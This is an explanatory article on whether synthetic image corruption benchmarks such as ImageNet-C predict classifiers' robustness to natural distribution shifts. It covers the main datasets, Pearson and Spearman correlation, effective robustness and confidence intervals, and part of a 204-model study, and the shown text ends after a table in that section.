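# Do synthetic corruption benchmarks predict robustness to natural distribution shifts?

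## Natural shifts, synthetic corruptions and the reason for using a proxy

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "goldfish" or "parachute". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Developers fit the network to a large set of labelled pictures, the training data, and then count how often it correctly labels pictures they held back. Researchers usually use ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and most papers report results on its 50,000 validation images. A model's clean accuracy is the share of test pictures it labels correctly when they come from the same source as the training pictures.

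In use, pictures tend to come from somewhere else: another camera, another country, worse weather. Distribution shift is the general term for such a difference between the training data and the data a model meets later. Accuracy usually falls under a shift, and a model is robust to the extent that it doesn't. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, divide shifts by origin. A natural distribution shift (natural shift for short) arises in unmodified images. A synthetic shift comes from altering existing images in order to test robustness. Synthetic corruptions are the everyday kind of synthetic shift: programmed changes such as added noise or simulated fog, usually with a set severity. (Taori and colleagues also count adversarial examples as synthetic, meaning alterations that someone computes to fool a model. Those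 raise different questions.)

Papers use the term "natural corruptions" inconsistently. *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) uses it for natural shifts, while *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, uses it for a set of images damaged by software. Classifying by origin avoids this confusion. A corruption is synthetic if a program altered an existing image, however real it looks, and a shift is natural if nobody altered the image, even when the image is a pencil sketch.

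### One street in two kinds of fog

For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) filmed streets in Switzerland in fog, rain, snow and darkness, then drove the same routes again in clear daylight and matched the two recordings by GPS. Each foggy street therefore also has a clear picture taken from roughly the same spot.

The foggy picture is an example of natural shift, and it differs from its clear partner in more than fog. The team took it on a different drive, so the traffic is different, and they mounted the camera behind the windshield in fog but in front of it in clear weather. These differences came with the change in weather and were not chosen as part of a test.

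Now give the clear picture to a program instead. A common method draws a random cloud-like pattern and lays it over the image. Everything underneath stays where it was, down to the shadows of a bright day. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, object that such overlays ignore the geometry of the scene, whereas real fog gets denser further from the camera. Their own program uses the standard optical model of fog:

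$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,(1 - t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

Here $R(x)$ is the clear image at pixel $x$, $A$ is the light of the surrounding air, $d(x)$ is the distance to the object shown at that pixel, and $\beta$ sets the thickness of the fog. The fraction of the object's own light that reaches the camera is $t(x)$. With $\beta$ at 0.03 per metre (an illustrative value), about 74% of the light from a car 10 metres away reaches the camera, but only about 5% from a house 100 metres away. This imitates fog better, but the corruption is still synthetic, and the traffic and shadows are still those of the clear day.

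### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard set of synthetic corruptions. It consists of ImageNet's validation images run through fifteen programs, which fall into four groups.

| Group | Corruption types | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
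| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a textured pane, a camera that moves sideways or toward the object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, mist, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting conditions, local stretching, enlarged low-resolution images, file compression |

Each type comes in five severities, which gives 75 corrupted versions of every image and about 3.75 million images in all. None of them needs a new label, because the corruption doesn't change what object the image shows. The original label is less certain to fit at the highest severities, as Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the range as running "from negligible to pulverizing". Where possible, the programs also vary the corruption from image to image, so the fog, for example, differs between pictures. Developers can tune their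 models on four further types, one per group, without using the test itself. Some later papers include these four, so *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) counts 19 types and 95 test sets.

To score a model, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates over the five severities of a corruption and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

$$CE_c^f = \left(\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f\right) \Big/ \left(\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)$$

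$E_{s,c}^f$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps hard corruptions from dominating the average. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these ratios over all fifteen corruption types. AlexNet therefore scores 100%, and lower is better.

ImageNet-P, from the same paper, turns each validation image into sequences of more than 30 frames. In each sequence, one of ten slight changes, such as a tilt or a one-pixel shift, accumulates or recurs. The score is how often the model's predicted label changes within a sequence, again relative to AlexNet.

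### The natural test sets

Five natural test sets for ImageNet classifiers recur in this literature.

ImageNet-V2 is the mildest of the natural shifts considered here. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) repeated ImageNet's collection procedure as closely as possible to gather 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, but classifiers' accuracy was still 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) cites a reanalysis that puts the drop at only 3.6% after correcting for biases in how the images were selected.

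ObjectNet differs from ImageNet in how objects are placed and photographed. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph household objects at home, with the room, the object's rotation and the viewpoint chosen at random, so a chair may lie on its side in a bathroom. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 classes. On the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet, they report a performance drop of 40–45%.

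ImageNet-A holds 7,500 unmodified images in 200 ImageNet classes. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded a large pool of pictures and kept only those that two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, both misclassified. The images also fool other networks, but because they were selected using ResNet-50's mistakes, a model's low score partly measures its resemblance to ResNet-50.

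ImageNet-R changes the style of the images. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to leave out paintings and drawings. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately collected 30,000 such renditions of objects from 200 classes, including paintings, toys, embroidery and tattoos.

ImageNet-Sketch removes colour and most texture. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) describes how the dataset was built. The team searched Google Images for black-and-white sketches of all 1,000 classes, cleaned the results by hand and kept 50 per class, adding flipped and rotated copies where a class had too few. ImageNet-R includes line drawings from this set, so agreement between results on the two datasets is not fully independent evidence.

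### The case for a proxy and what it assumes

A proxy is an easier test used in place of a harder one because people expect the results to agree. The work needed to build a natural test set depends on the task. Sakaridis and colleagues needed labels for every pixel, which took 3.3 hours per image, or about 13,200 hours for 4,006 images. That is more than six years of full-time work for one person. Labeling whole images takes much less time. Barbu and colleagues estimate a minute and a half per photograph at $10 an hour, so their 95,824 photographs cost roughly $24,000 in wages before checking, which removed about 48% of them. For ImageNet-A, careful people were the scarce resource. Graduate students spent several months on it, and in the dragonfly class they narrowed 81,413 downloaded images to 80.

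Software avoids nearly all of this, since the labels already exist. A tester can also increase one parameter step by step and measure how accuracy falls. Because the image is otherwise the same, the programmed change must have caused the fall. Natural sets rarely allow this kind of control. Sakaridis and colleagues, for example, deliberately kept only the stretches where the bad weather was intense. A compromise is to photograph existing images again. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) tests 44 models on 1,000 ImageNet images under 18 synthetic conditions and also on camera recaptures of the same images from screens and prints. The recaptures keep the comparison matched, but someone has to take the photographs.

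Synthetic tests are convenient, but they are informative about natural shifts only if models that keep their accuracy under the synthetic change also keep it under the natural one. This assumption often goes unstated. It is at least plausible for blur or fog, since the synthetic and natural versions both remove contrast and fine detail. It's hard to see why it should hold for many other shifts, such as a chair turned on its side or a lighthouse drawn as a cartoon, which none of the fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C reproduces. Robustness can fail to transfer even between synthetic corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich recount earlier work in which networks trained on one type of blur did not become robust to other blurs.

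Making synthetic corruptions realistic does not establish that they predict robustness to natural shifts. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for crowd-counting programs, tunes its synthetic rain and snow until selected image statistics fall within the range of real bad-weather photographs. The paper warns that this checks only appearance and leaves open whether robustness rankings carry over to real weather. Much of the field is less careful. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, describe the ImageNet-C corruptions as "extensively validated to reflect realistic distribution shifts" and rely on that claim in their tests of neural networks. Published findings conflict on whether robustness transfers from synthetic to natural shifts. Taori and colleagues found little to no transfer in many cases, while Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found that gains can transfer.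 Laugros and colleagues concluded in 2021 that nobody really knew in which circumstances the proxy works.

### Three uses of a proxy

Whether the premise holds also depends on what someone wants from the score, and people want at least three different things.

One use of a proxy is to rank models, for example to pick the best of ten for a job. This only requires the order to carry over, not the actual percentages. If model A beats model B in simulated fog, it should also beat B in real fog. That is fairly easy to achieve, partly because a generally better model tends to be better at everything. On ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues found the models in almost exactly the same order as on the original test. So a corruption benchmark that ranks models correctly under a natural shift may add nothing to clean accuracy, which is even easier to measure.

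Another use of a proxy is to estimate how many points of accuracy a system will lose under a shift such as fog. Laugros and colleagues say that industry generally measures robustness this way. Ranking models by their accuracy under the shift doesn't show how much each one loses. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate under the shift but loses nearly three times as much. Models can also rank differently on the two measures in ImageNet-C. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, far better than AlexNet's 100%, but when Hendrycks and Dietterich score only the increase in errors over clean images, ResNet-50 is slightly worse than AlexNet, at 105%.

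Estimating a loss also requires the severity levels to correspond to real conditions, and it isn't clear that they do. Severity 3 fog does not correspond to any stated visibility in metres, and the mCE gives frost on the lens the same weight as JPEG compression, although a service that handles web photographs will encounter compression constantly and frost hardly ever. *Failure or Drift?* (2026), a study of systems that map their surroundings from a single moving camera, does not use synthetic corruptions to estimate losses. It judges them by whether they reproduce the way systems fail and the ranking of methods, without requiring the errors to be equal in size.

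The remaining use is to choose training methods. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that adding images repainted in artistic styles to the training data lowers ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 69.3%. A developer who adopts the method on that evidence assumes that the improvement will carry over to natural shifts. This assumption is risky because a method can improve the score by teaching the network something specific to the synthetic corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions for this reason, but a method can still fit them indirectly, especially if developers try many methods and keep the one that scores best. A benchmark might therefore rank fifty existing models correctly, because they differ a great deal in general quality, and still mislead a developer comparing two versions of one network that may differ only in how they were trained.

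## How the correlation between two benchmarks is computed

Nearly all studies that test the proxy assumption follow the same procedure. Researchers score a set of trained models on a synthetic benchmark and a natural one, then compute a correlation coefficient between the two sets of scores. The coefficient lies between −1 and 1, and a high value means that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the other.

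Each model has one pair of scores, one on each benchmark, so the sample size is the number of models. The 3.75 million images of ImageNet-C make each model's score very precise, but twenty models still give only twenty points to correlate.

The correlation also depends on which models are included. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions. When they included only models whose developers had tried to improve robustness by means other than extra data or adversarial training (training on images altered to fool the model), the same formula gave 0.76 for the same two benchmarks.

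### Pearson's r and Spearman's ρ

The usual coefficient is Pearson's $r$. Suppose model $i$ scores $x_i$ on one benchmark and $y_i$ on the other. Let $u_i$ be the distance of $x_i$ from the average score of all $n$ models on the first benchmark, positive if the model is above average and negative if it is below, and let $v_i$ be the same for the second. Then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

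A model adds to the numerator if it is above average on both benchmarks or below average on both, and subtracts from it if it is above average on one and below average on the other. The denominator scales the result so that $r$ is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and −1 when they lie on a falling one. $R^2$, the square of $r$, is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for. An $r$ of 0.71 means that the line accounts for about half of the variation.

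Pearson's $r$ ignores where the line lies and how steep it is. *A Critical Review of Ultra-Short-Term Heart Rate Variability Norms Research* gives the example of a heart monitor that always reads ten beats per minute too high. Its readings correlate perfectly with those of an accurate monitor, and every one of them is wrong. In the same way, a corruption benchmark could reach $r = 1$ against a natural one although every model scored 20 points lower on it. That would be fine for ranking models but misleading for anyone who took the corrupted score as an estimate of real accuracy. (A tester who knew the line could correct for the offset, but fitting the line takes natural data.)

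Spearman's rank correlation, written $\rho$, uses only the order of the models. Rank the models on each benchmark and let $d_i$ be the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. If there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A rank correlation equals 1 whenever both benchmarks put the models in the same order, even if the relation between the scores is curved. The drawback is that it ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so two models that swap places lower the correlation by the same amount whether they are a tenth of a point or ten points apart.

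The two coefficients can differ greatly. Suppose four good models score 90, 91, 92 and 93 on a natural test and 83, 82, 81 and 80 on a synthetic one, while a fifth, poor model scores 50 and 40. Pearson's $r$ is 0.99, because nearly all the variation lies between the poor model and the other four. Spearman's $\rho$ is 0, because both tests rank the poor model last but put the other four in opposite orders. Choosing among the good models by their synthetic scores would therefore give worse results on the natural test than choosing at random.

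### One number is not enough: a face recognition study

In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tested whether pictures of invented people can replace photographs of real ones in face recognition benchmarks. Their synthetic pictures come from image generators and are not corrupted photographs, but the statistical problem is the same. They ran 24 models on 12 synthetic and 7 real datasets. Each model judges whether two pictures show the same person. One score is the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a model wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects true matches.

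On this score, the synthetic dataset SynMulti-PIE has an average $r$ of 0.85 with the seven real datasets, the lowest value the team counts as "strong". Its average $\rho$ is −0.10, so it is useless for ranking the models. A few very weak models would be enough to produce this pattern, as in the invented example. The best synthetic datasets do well on both coefficients. For example, MorphFace, which was built for training models, reaches an $r$ of 0.98 and a $\rho$ of 0.89.

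Even two good coefficients leave something out, and so Borsukiewicz and colleagues add the mean absolute error, the average gap between a model's scores on two datasets regardless of sign:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert y_i - x_i\rvert$$

They also use a stricter score than the equal error rate, the share of true matches that a model rejects when its threshold is set to accept only one non-matching pair in 1,000. MorphFace ranks models about equally well on both, with a $\rho$ of 0.89 on the equal error rate and 0.88 on the stricter score. But the mean absolute error is 3.6 percentage points on the first and 12.3 points on the second, partly because rejection rates are higher at a strict threshold, which leaves more room for error. Neither coefficient reflects the size of these errors. Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that the dataset can directly replace real ones for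 measuring accuracy and the equal error rate, but can only rank models on the stricter scores.

The study also reports how well real datasets correlate with one another, which is a sensible standard for judging a proxy. On the strictest score, whose threshold allows no false matches, each real dataset's average $\rho$ with the other real ones is between 0.58 and 0.78. MorphFace's average is 0.79, which is as high as one could reasonably expect from a proxy. On the one-in-1,000 score, where most of the real datasets average about 0.95 with each other, 0.79 would be a poor result.

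Verbal labels are less helpful because fields use them differently. Borsukiewicz and colleagues adopt a scale on which a correlation of 0.71 is "moderate", while *Raiders of the Lost Correlation* reports that medical researchers often call anything above 0.7 "very strong".

### Raw accuracy, residual robustness and effective robustness

Researchers also have to choose which quantity to put in the two lists. Studies of corruptions use three, and the choice can reverse the sign of the correlation.

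Raw accuracy is the share of images a model labels correctly under the shift, so it reflects the model's general quality as well as its robustness.

Residual robustness is the accuracy a model loses:

$$R(f) = \text{acc}_1(f) - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is clean accuracy and $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy under the shift, so a larger value is worse. Laugros and colleagues, who use this measure, note that two models' losses are comparable only if their clean accuracies are comparable. For example, a model with a clean accuracy of 10% can't lose more than 10 points. They say this condition holds in all their experiments, but their models range from ResNet-18, a small network, to a large ResNeXt trained on extra data. Such networks have clean accuracies of 69.8% and 84.2% in Taori and colleagues' list, a gap wide enough for clean accuracy to affect the correlations.

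Effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues introduced, tries to remove clean accuracy altogether. It is the accuracy under the shift minus the accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy:

$$E(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

The function $\beta$ supplies the expectation. To find it, Taori and colleagues take only what they call standard models, which trained on ImageNet's usual training images without any special measures for robustness. They convert both accuracies to the logit scale and fit a straight line:

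$$\text{logit}(\beta(x)) = a + b\,\text{logit}(x), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the line predicts 68% accuracy under the shift for a model with 80% clean accuracy, and the model reaches 71%, its effective robustness is 3 percentage points. The logit scale stretches the ends of the accuracy range. Going from 95% to 97.5% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 52.5% cuts them by only a twentieth, and the first step is about seven times as long on the logit scale. A line fitted on this scale also can't predict an accuracy above 100%.

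### Five invented models

The following table uses invented accuracies, in percent, for five models to show how much the choice matters. The last two columns give each model's distance from a straight line fitted to all five, with clean accuracy as the predictor.

| Model | Clean | Natural | Corrupted | Natural loss | Corrupted loss | Natural, distance from line | Corrupted, distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
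| A | 70 | 59 | 38 | 11 | 32 | +1 | −2 |
| B | 74 | 61 | 48 | 13 | 26 | −1 | +2 |
| C | 78 | 66 | 52 | 12 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 82 | 69 | 60 | 13 | 22 | −1 | +2 |
| E | 86 | 75 | 62 | 11 | 24 | +1 | −2 |

The raw accuracies on the natural and corrupted tests correlate at 0.93, and the models rank in the same order on both tests, so Spearman's $\rho$ is 1. The losses (the residual robustness) correlate at −0.53. The distances from the line correlate at −1.00, and every model that beats its expected accuracy on natural images falls short of it on corrupted ones.

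All three numbers are correct. They differ because clean accuracy accounts for most of the variation in both scores. Each extra point of clean accuracy brings one point on the natural test and 1.5 on the corrupted test. The squared differences from the average add up to 164 for the natural scores, and the fitted line accounts for 160 of that. For the corrupted scores, it accounts for 360 of 376. The raw correlation is 0.93 mainly because both scores rise with clean accuracy, and the small disagreements between them barely affect it.

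The partial correlation removes that common influence. Write $n$ for the natural score, $c$ for the corrupted score and $a$ for clean accuracy. Then

$$r_{nc\cdot a} = \frac{r_{nc} - r_{na}\,r_{ca}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{na}^2)(1-r_{ca}^2)}}$$

The product $r_{na}\,r_{ca}$ is the correlation the two scores would have if clean accuracy were the only thing connecting them. Here it is 0.988 × 0.978 = 0.966. The actual correlation, although high at 0.934, is lower than this by 0.032, so the numerator is −0.032. The denominator, which measures how much variation clean accuracy leaves unexplained, is also 0.032. The ratio is therefore −1.00, the same as the correlation between the distances from the two lines.

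Residual robustness gives an intermediate correlation because subtracting clean accuracy fully removes its influence only if each extra point of clean accuracy comes with exactly one extra point under the shift. This is true of the natural test, but on the corrupted test each extra point comes with one and a half. Better models therefore lose less on the corrupted test, and clean accuracy still accounts for 40 of the 56 units of squared variation in those losses. This weakens the correlation from −1.00 to −0.53. With other slopes, the distortion can be worse. If better models lost less on both tests, the two lists of losses would tend to correlate positively for that reason alone.

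Effective robustness is similar to the partial correlation but differs in two ways. First, it uses a line fitted on the logit scale, which in this example changes the result from −1.00 to about −0.93 if all five models are included in the fit. Second, $\beta$ is normally estimated from standard models only. When researchers then correlate the effective robustness of other models, those values can still rise or fall with clean accuracy because the line was fitted without those models.

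The correlations of 0.93 and −1.00 are both valid, but they matter for different purposes. The corrupted test correctly identifies the best of these five models, although clean accuracy would have done so too. The same test would lead a developer comparing training methods at similar clean accuracy to choose the wrong one. The distances from the line are also at most two points, so chance affects them more. A test of 10,000 images measures an accuracy of 60% with a standard error of about half a point, which is negligible when models differ by 16 points but serious when they differ by one or two.

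### How closely real scores follow clean accuracy

Real benchmarks often resemble the invented ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, most of them on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The models ranged from old methods such as random forests to modern neural networks. For each shift, they plotted accuracy under the shift against clean accuracy on the probit scale, which stretches the ends of the range much as the logit does, and fitted a straight line.

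| Training data | Test under shift | Kind of shift | $R^2$ of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Natural: new photographs, same procedure | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Natural: new pictures, same procedure | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | Synthetic | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | Synthetic | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | Synthetic | 0.44 |
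| Camelyon17 | Tissue slides from a new hospital | Natural | 0.40 |

CIFAR-10-C is the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C. On the shifts with a tight line, training longer, using more training images or changing the settings moved a model along the line but not off it. The last two rows show that not every shift has a tight line, and that natural shifts can be as irregular as synthetic ones. On the tissue slides, models with 95% clean accuracy scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% at the new hospital.

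Two benchmarks that both follow clean accuracy closely on the same models must also correlate strongly with each other. If one set of models had both of the $R^2$ values in the table for CIFAR-10.1 and synthetic fog, then by the partial correlation formula the raw correlation between the two would be at least 0.985 on the probit scale. This would be true even if the deviations from the two lines were exactly opposed, as they are for the five invented models. We would therefore learn almost nothing about fog from a reported correlation of 0.99 for this pair, and a corruption that follows clean accuracy this closely adds very little information beyond clean accuracy.

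Under Gaussian noise, by contrast, models with the same clean accuracy vary widely in accuracy, so a noise test measures something that clean accuracy doesn't. The $R^2$ of the line can't show whether this also matters under natural shifts. Miller and colleagues also found that, for every corruption they compared, accuracy follows a line more closely on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, but they don't establish why.

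Taori and colleagues describe a case in which clean accuracy may have misled researchers. An earlier study had found correlations near 0.95 between accuracy under colour changes, such as altered brightness or saturation, and the ability to label neighbouring video frames correctly. Taori and colleagues used effective robustness, which adjusts for clean accuracy, and got correlations between 0.1 and 0.5. They had also cleaned the video data more carefully, which may explain part of the difference. For a more direct check, they compared an ordinary model with one trained on pictures with altered saturation. On such pictures, the ordinary model lost 12% of accuracy and the other lost only 1%, but on video their losses were almost the same, at 19% and 18%.

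### A model of why the lines appear, and why noise breaks them

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of these patterns. Suppose there are only two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and each picture is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions. The pictures of one class form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud around a centre $\mu$, those of the other class a cloud around $-\mu$, and both clouds have the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A linear classifier is a direction $\theta$ in this space, and it assigns each point to a class according to which side of a dividing plane the point falls on. Its clean accuracy is

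$$\text{acc}_1 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\lVert\theta\rVert\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy is high when $\theta$ points along the line between the two centres and the clouds are narrow.

Now let the shift move the centre from $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu + \delta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and change the width of the clouds from $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$. Applying the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$ to the new accuracy gives

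$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1) + \frac{\delta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, the same for every classifier. The second term is a classifier's distance from that line, and it depends on how far $\theta$ points in the direction of the shift. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen independently of it, so this term is small and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. All classifiers then lie close to one line, even though the shift lowers their accuracy. The argument fails if $\theta$ is not independent of $\Delta$, for example because the training data contained something like the shift.

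Noise breaks the line for another reason. Real pictures don't vary equally in every direction. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so broad patches of light and dark vary a great deal from picture to picture and fine detail varies little. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records the variance in each direction, clean accuracy depends on $\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta$ in place of $\lVert\theta\rVert^2\sigma^2$. Independent noise of variance $s^2$ on every pixel multiplies this quantity by

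$$1 + \frac{s^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}$$

and this factor differs between classifiers. Suppose the variance is 0.5 in some directions and 0.005 in others, and the noise adds 0.125 everywhere. A classifier that uses only the high-variance directions faces 1.25 times as much variance as before. One that uses only the low-variance directions faces 26 times as much. The two may have had the same clean accuracy, and nothing in that number would have revealed the difference.

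Miller and colleagues tested this explanation. If it is correct, noise with the same covariance as the pictures should restore the line, because it multiplies the variance by the same factor in every direction. They generated such noise for CIFAR-10, and $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This is good evidence that the mismatch in covariance causes much of the irregularity. But the model is far simpler than real pictures, and Miller and colleagues say it can't predict which real shifts will follow a line.

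Taori and colleagues also point out a weakness in measuring robustness by the distance from a line. If a model starts on the line, replacing some of its answers, chosen at random, with random guesses lowers both accuracies but moves the model above the line, so it would count as having positive effective robustness. To guard against such cases, they use a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in a model's accuracy under the shift when a robustness method is applied. They regard a method as useful only if both measures are positive.

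### How far to trust a correlation from a few dozen models

A correlation score is an estimate, and with few models it is a rough one. The standard way to calculate its uncertainty is a transformation that the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1915:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

Because $r$ can't exceed 1, an estimate of a high correlation can fall further below the true value than above it. The transformed value $z$ has no upper limit, and its errors are roughly symmetric, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. Converting the values 1.96 standard errors below and above $z$ back to $r$ gives a 95% confidence interval.

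Laugros and colleagues used 21 models. For an $r$ of 0.71 from that many models, $z$ is 0.887 and its standard error is $1/\sqrt{18}$, or 0.236. The interval for $z$ runs from 0.425 to 1.349, which converts to an interval for $r$ of about 0.40 to 0.87. Squaring these limits gives the range for $R^2$, so the line might account for as little as 16% of the variation or as much as 76%. The two benchmarks are very probably related, but the proxy could be mediocre or good.

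For a partial correlation that removes one variable, the standard error is slightly larger, $1/\sqrt{n-4}$. With five models it equals 1, and even a partial correlation of −0.93 would have a confidence interval from −1.00 to 0.29. Even if the five invented models were real, they would be too few to show that the corrupted test is misleading.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues use another method, the bootstrap. They draw a random sample of 24 models from their 24, allowing repeats, and recompute the correlation. They do this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. A given model is missing from about 36% of the samples, so a correlation that depends on one or two extreme models falls sharply in many of them. The intervals showed that some correlations were less certain than their coefficients suggested. On recognition accuracy, most pairs of datasets had an $r$ above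 0.9. The intervals for pairs of real datasets had lower ends between 0.77 and 0.97, but for SynMulti-PIE and one other synthetic dataset some of the lower ends were negative.

Both methods assume that the models are independent draws from a larger population. *Confidence intervals for validation statistics with data truncation in genomic prediction*, which proposes Fisher's interval for genetic evaluations, notes that the assumption fails there. Related animals share genes, so a cousin adds less information than an unrelated animal would. Neural networks can be related in a similar way. Two versions of ResNet-50 share an architecture and usually the same training images, and one may have started from the other's trained weights. If the architecture copes badly with blur, both versions will fall on the same side of the line, and the second will add little evidence to the first.

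Counting related models as independent can make the confidence interval much too narrow. Suppose the 21 models were really seven models, each entered three times. The correlation would still be 0.71, and the formula with $n = 21$ would still give an interval of 0.40 to 0.87. With $n = 7$, the number of independent points, the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.95, which includes zero. Real variants are not exact copies, so the correct interval is somewhere between these two. In Laugros and colleagues' set, the 21 models come from only six architectures, and eight of them are versions of ResNet-50. These eight are worth including because they differ in how they were trained, which is the difference that matters in a robustness study, but it isn't safe to count them as eight separate pieces of evidence.

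A researcher can allow for this by drawing whole families of models in the bootstrap instead of single models, although six families are too few for a reliable interval. Adding more corruption benchmarks doesn't solve the problem, because every correlation still depends on the same 21 models. Averaging the correlations between a thousand synthetic benchmarks and one natural test only makes the result less dependent on the choice of corruptions.

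## 204 ImageNet classifiers compared on synthetic and natural tests

In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested the proxy assumption at about a hundred times the scale of earlier tests. They ran 204 trained ImageNet classifiers through 213 test settings, which took about a billion predictions. The classifiers range from AlexNet to large EfficientNets, and all are convolutional networks, which process a picture by sliding small filters across it. The study included no transformers or models trained on pictures with captions, both of which became common later, so the results describe an older population of models.

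### The models and the tests

The paper sorts its models into three groups and gives their sizes as 78, 86 and 30, which add up to only 194. The full list in an appendix labels 88 models as standard instead of 78, which brings the total to 204.

Of the 204 models, 88 are standard and 86 use a measure meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training, altered training images or a change to the architecture. Fourteen of these 86 are ResNet-50 models that the team trained on corrupted images, 13 on a single corruption each and one on a mixture of four. The remaining 30 models were trained on much more data than ImageNet provides, in some cases a billion Instagram images.

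The seven natural shifts are of three kinds. Four are dataset shifts, in which the test pictures were collected in a different way: ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, and single "anchor" frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust (1,109 frames) and YTBB-Robust (2,530 frames from YouTube). Two are consistency shifts, which use the same videos, but a model scores only if it correctly labels the anchor frame and all the similar frames around it (up to 20). For these two, accuracy on the anchor frames replaces clean accuracy. The seventh is ImageNet-A. Because its makers selected pictures that ResNet-50 misclassified, models with lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while for models with higher clean accuracy, each extra percentage point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted two lines to the ImageNet-A results instead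 of one.

The synthetic tests include 38 corruptions, but only 20 are distinct. Eighteen appear twice, once computed in memory during the test and once as saved files from the public ImageNet-C dataset. The team kept both versions because saving a picture as a JPEG can itself change a model's accuracy. They also tested models on a version of ImageNet repainted in artistic styles and on four adversarial attacks. In an attack, a program changes the pixels in many small steps, each chosen to push the model toward an error, but stays within a fixed limit. One such limit is that no pixel may change by more than 2 of its 255 brightness levels. The attacks need so much computation that, for most models, the team ran them on only a tenth of the images.

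### The average over all corruptions

Taori and colleagues correlated the models' effective robustness across the tests, leaving out the standard models because those set the expected accuracy. Effective robustness to the average of all corruptions correlates only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 ($r = 0.24$). For the adversarial attacks, the correlation is −0.05.

Three models with nearly the same clean accuracy illustrate why the correlation is so low (accuracies in percent, effective robustness in percentage points):

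| Model | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy on corruptions | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 42.1 | −0.4 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.1 |
| ResNet-152, trained on 11,000 classes | 76.2 | 47.3 | +2.1 |

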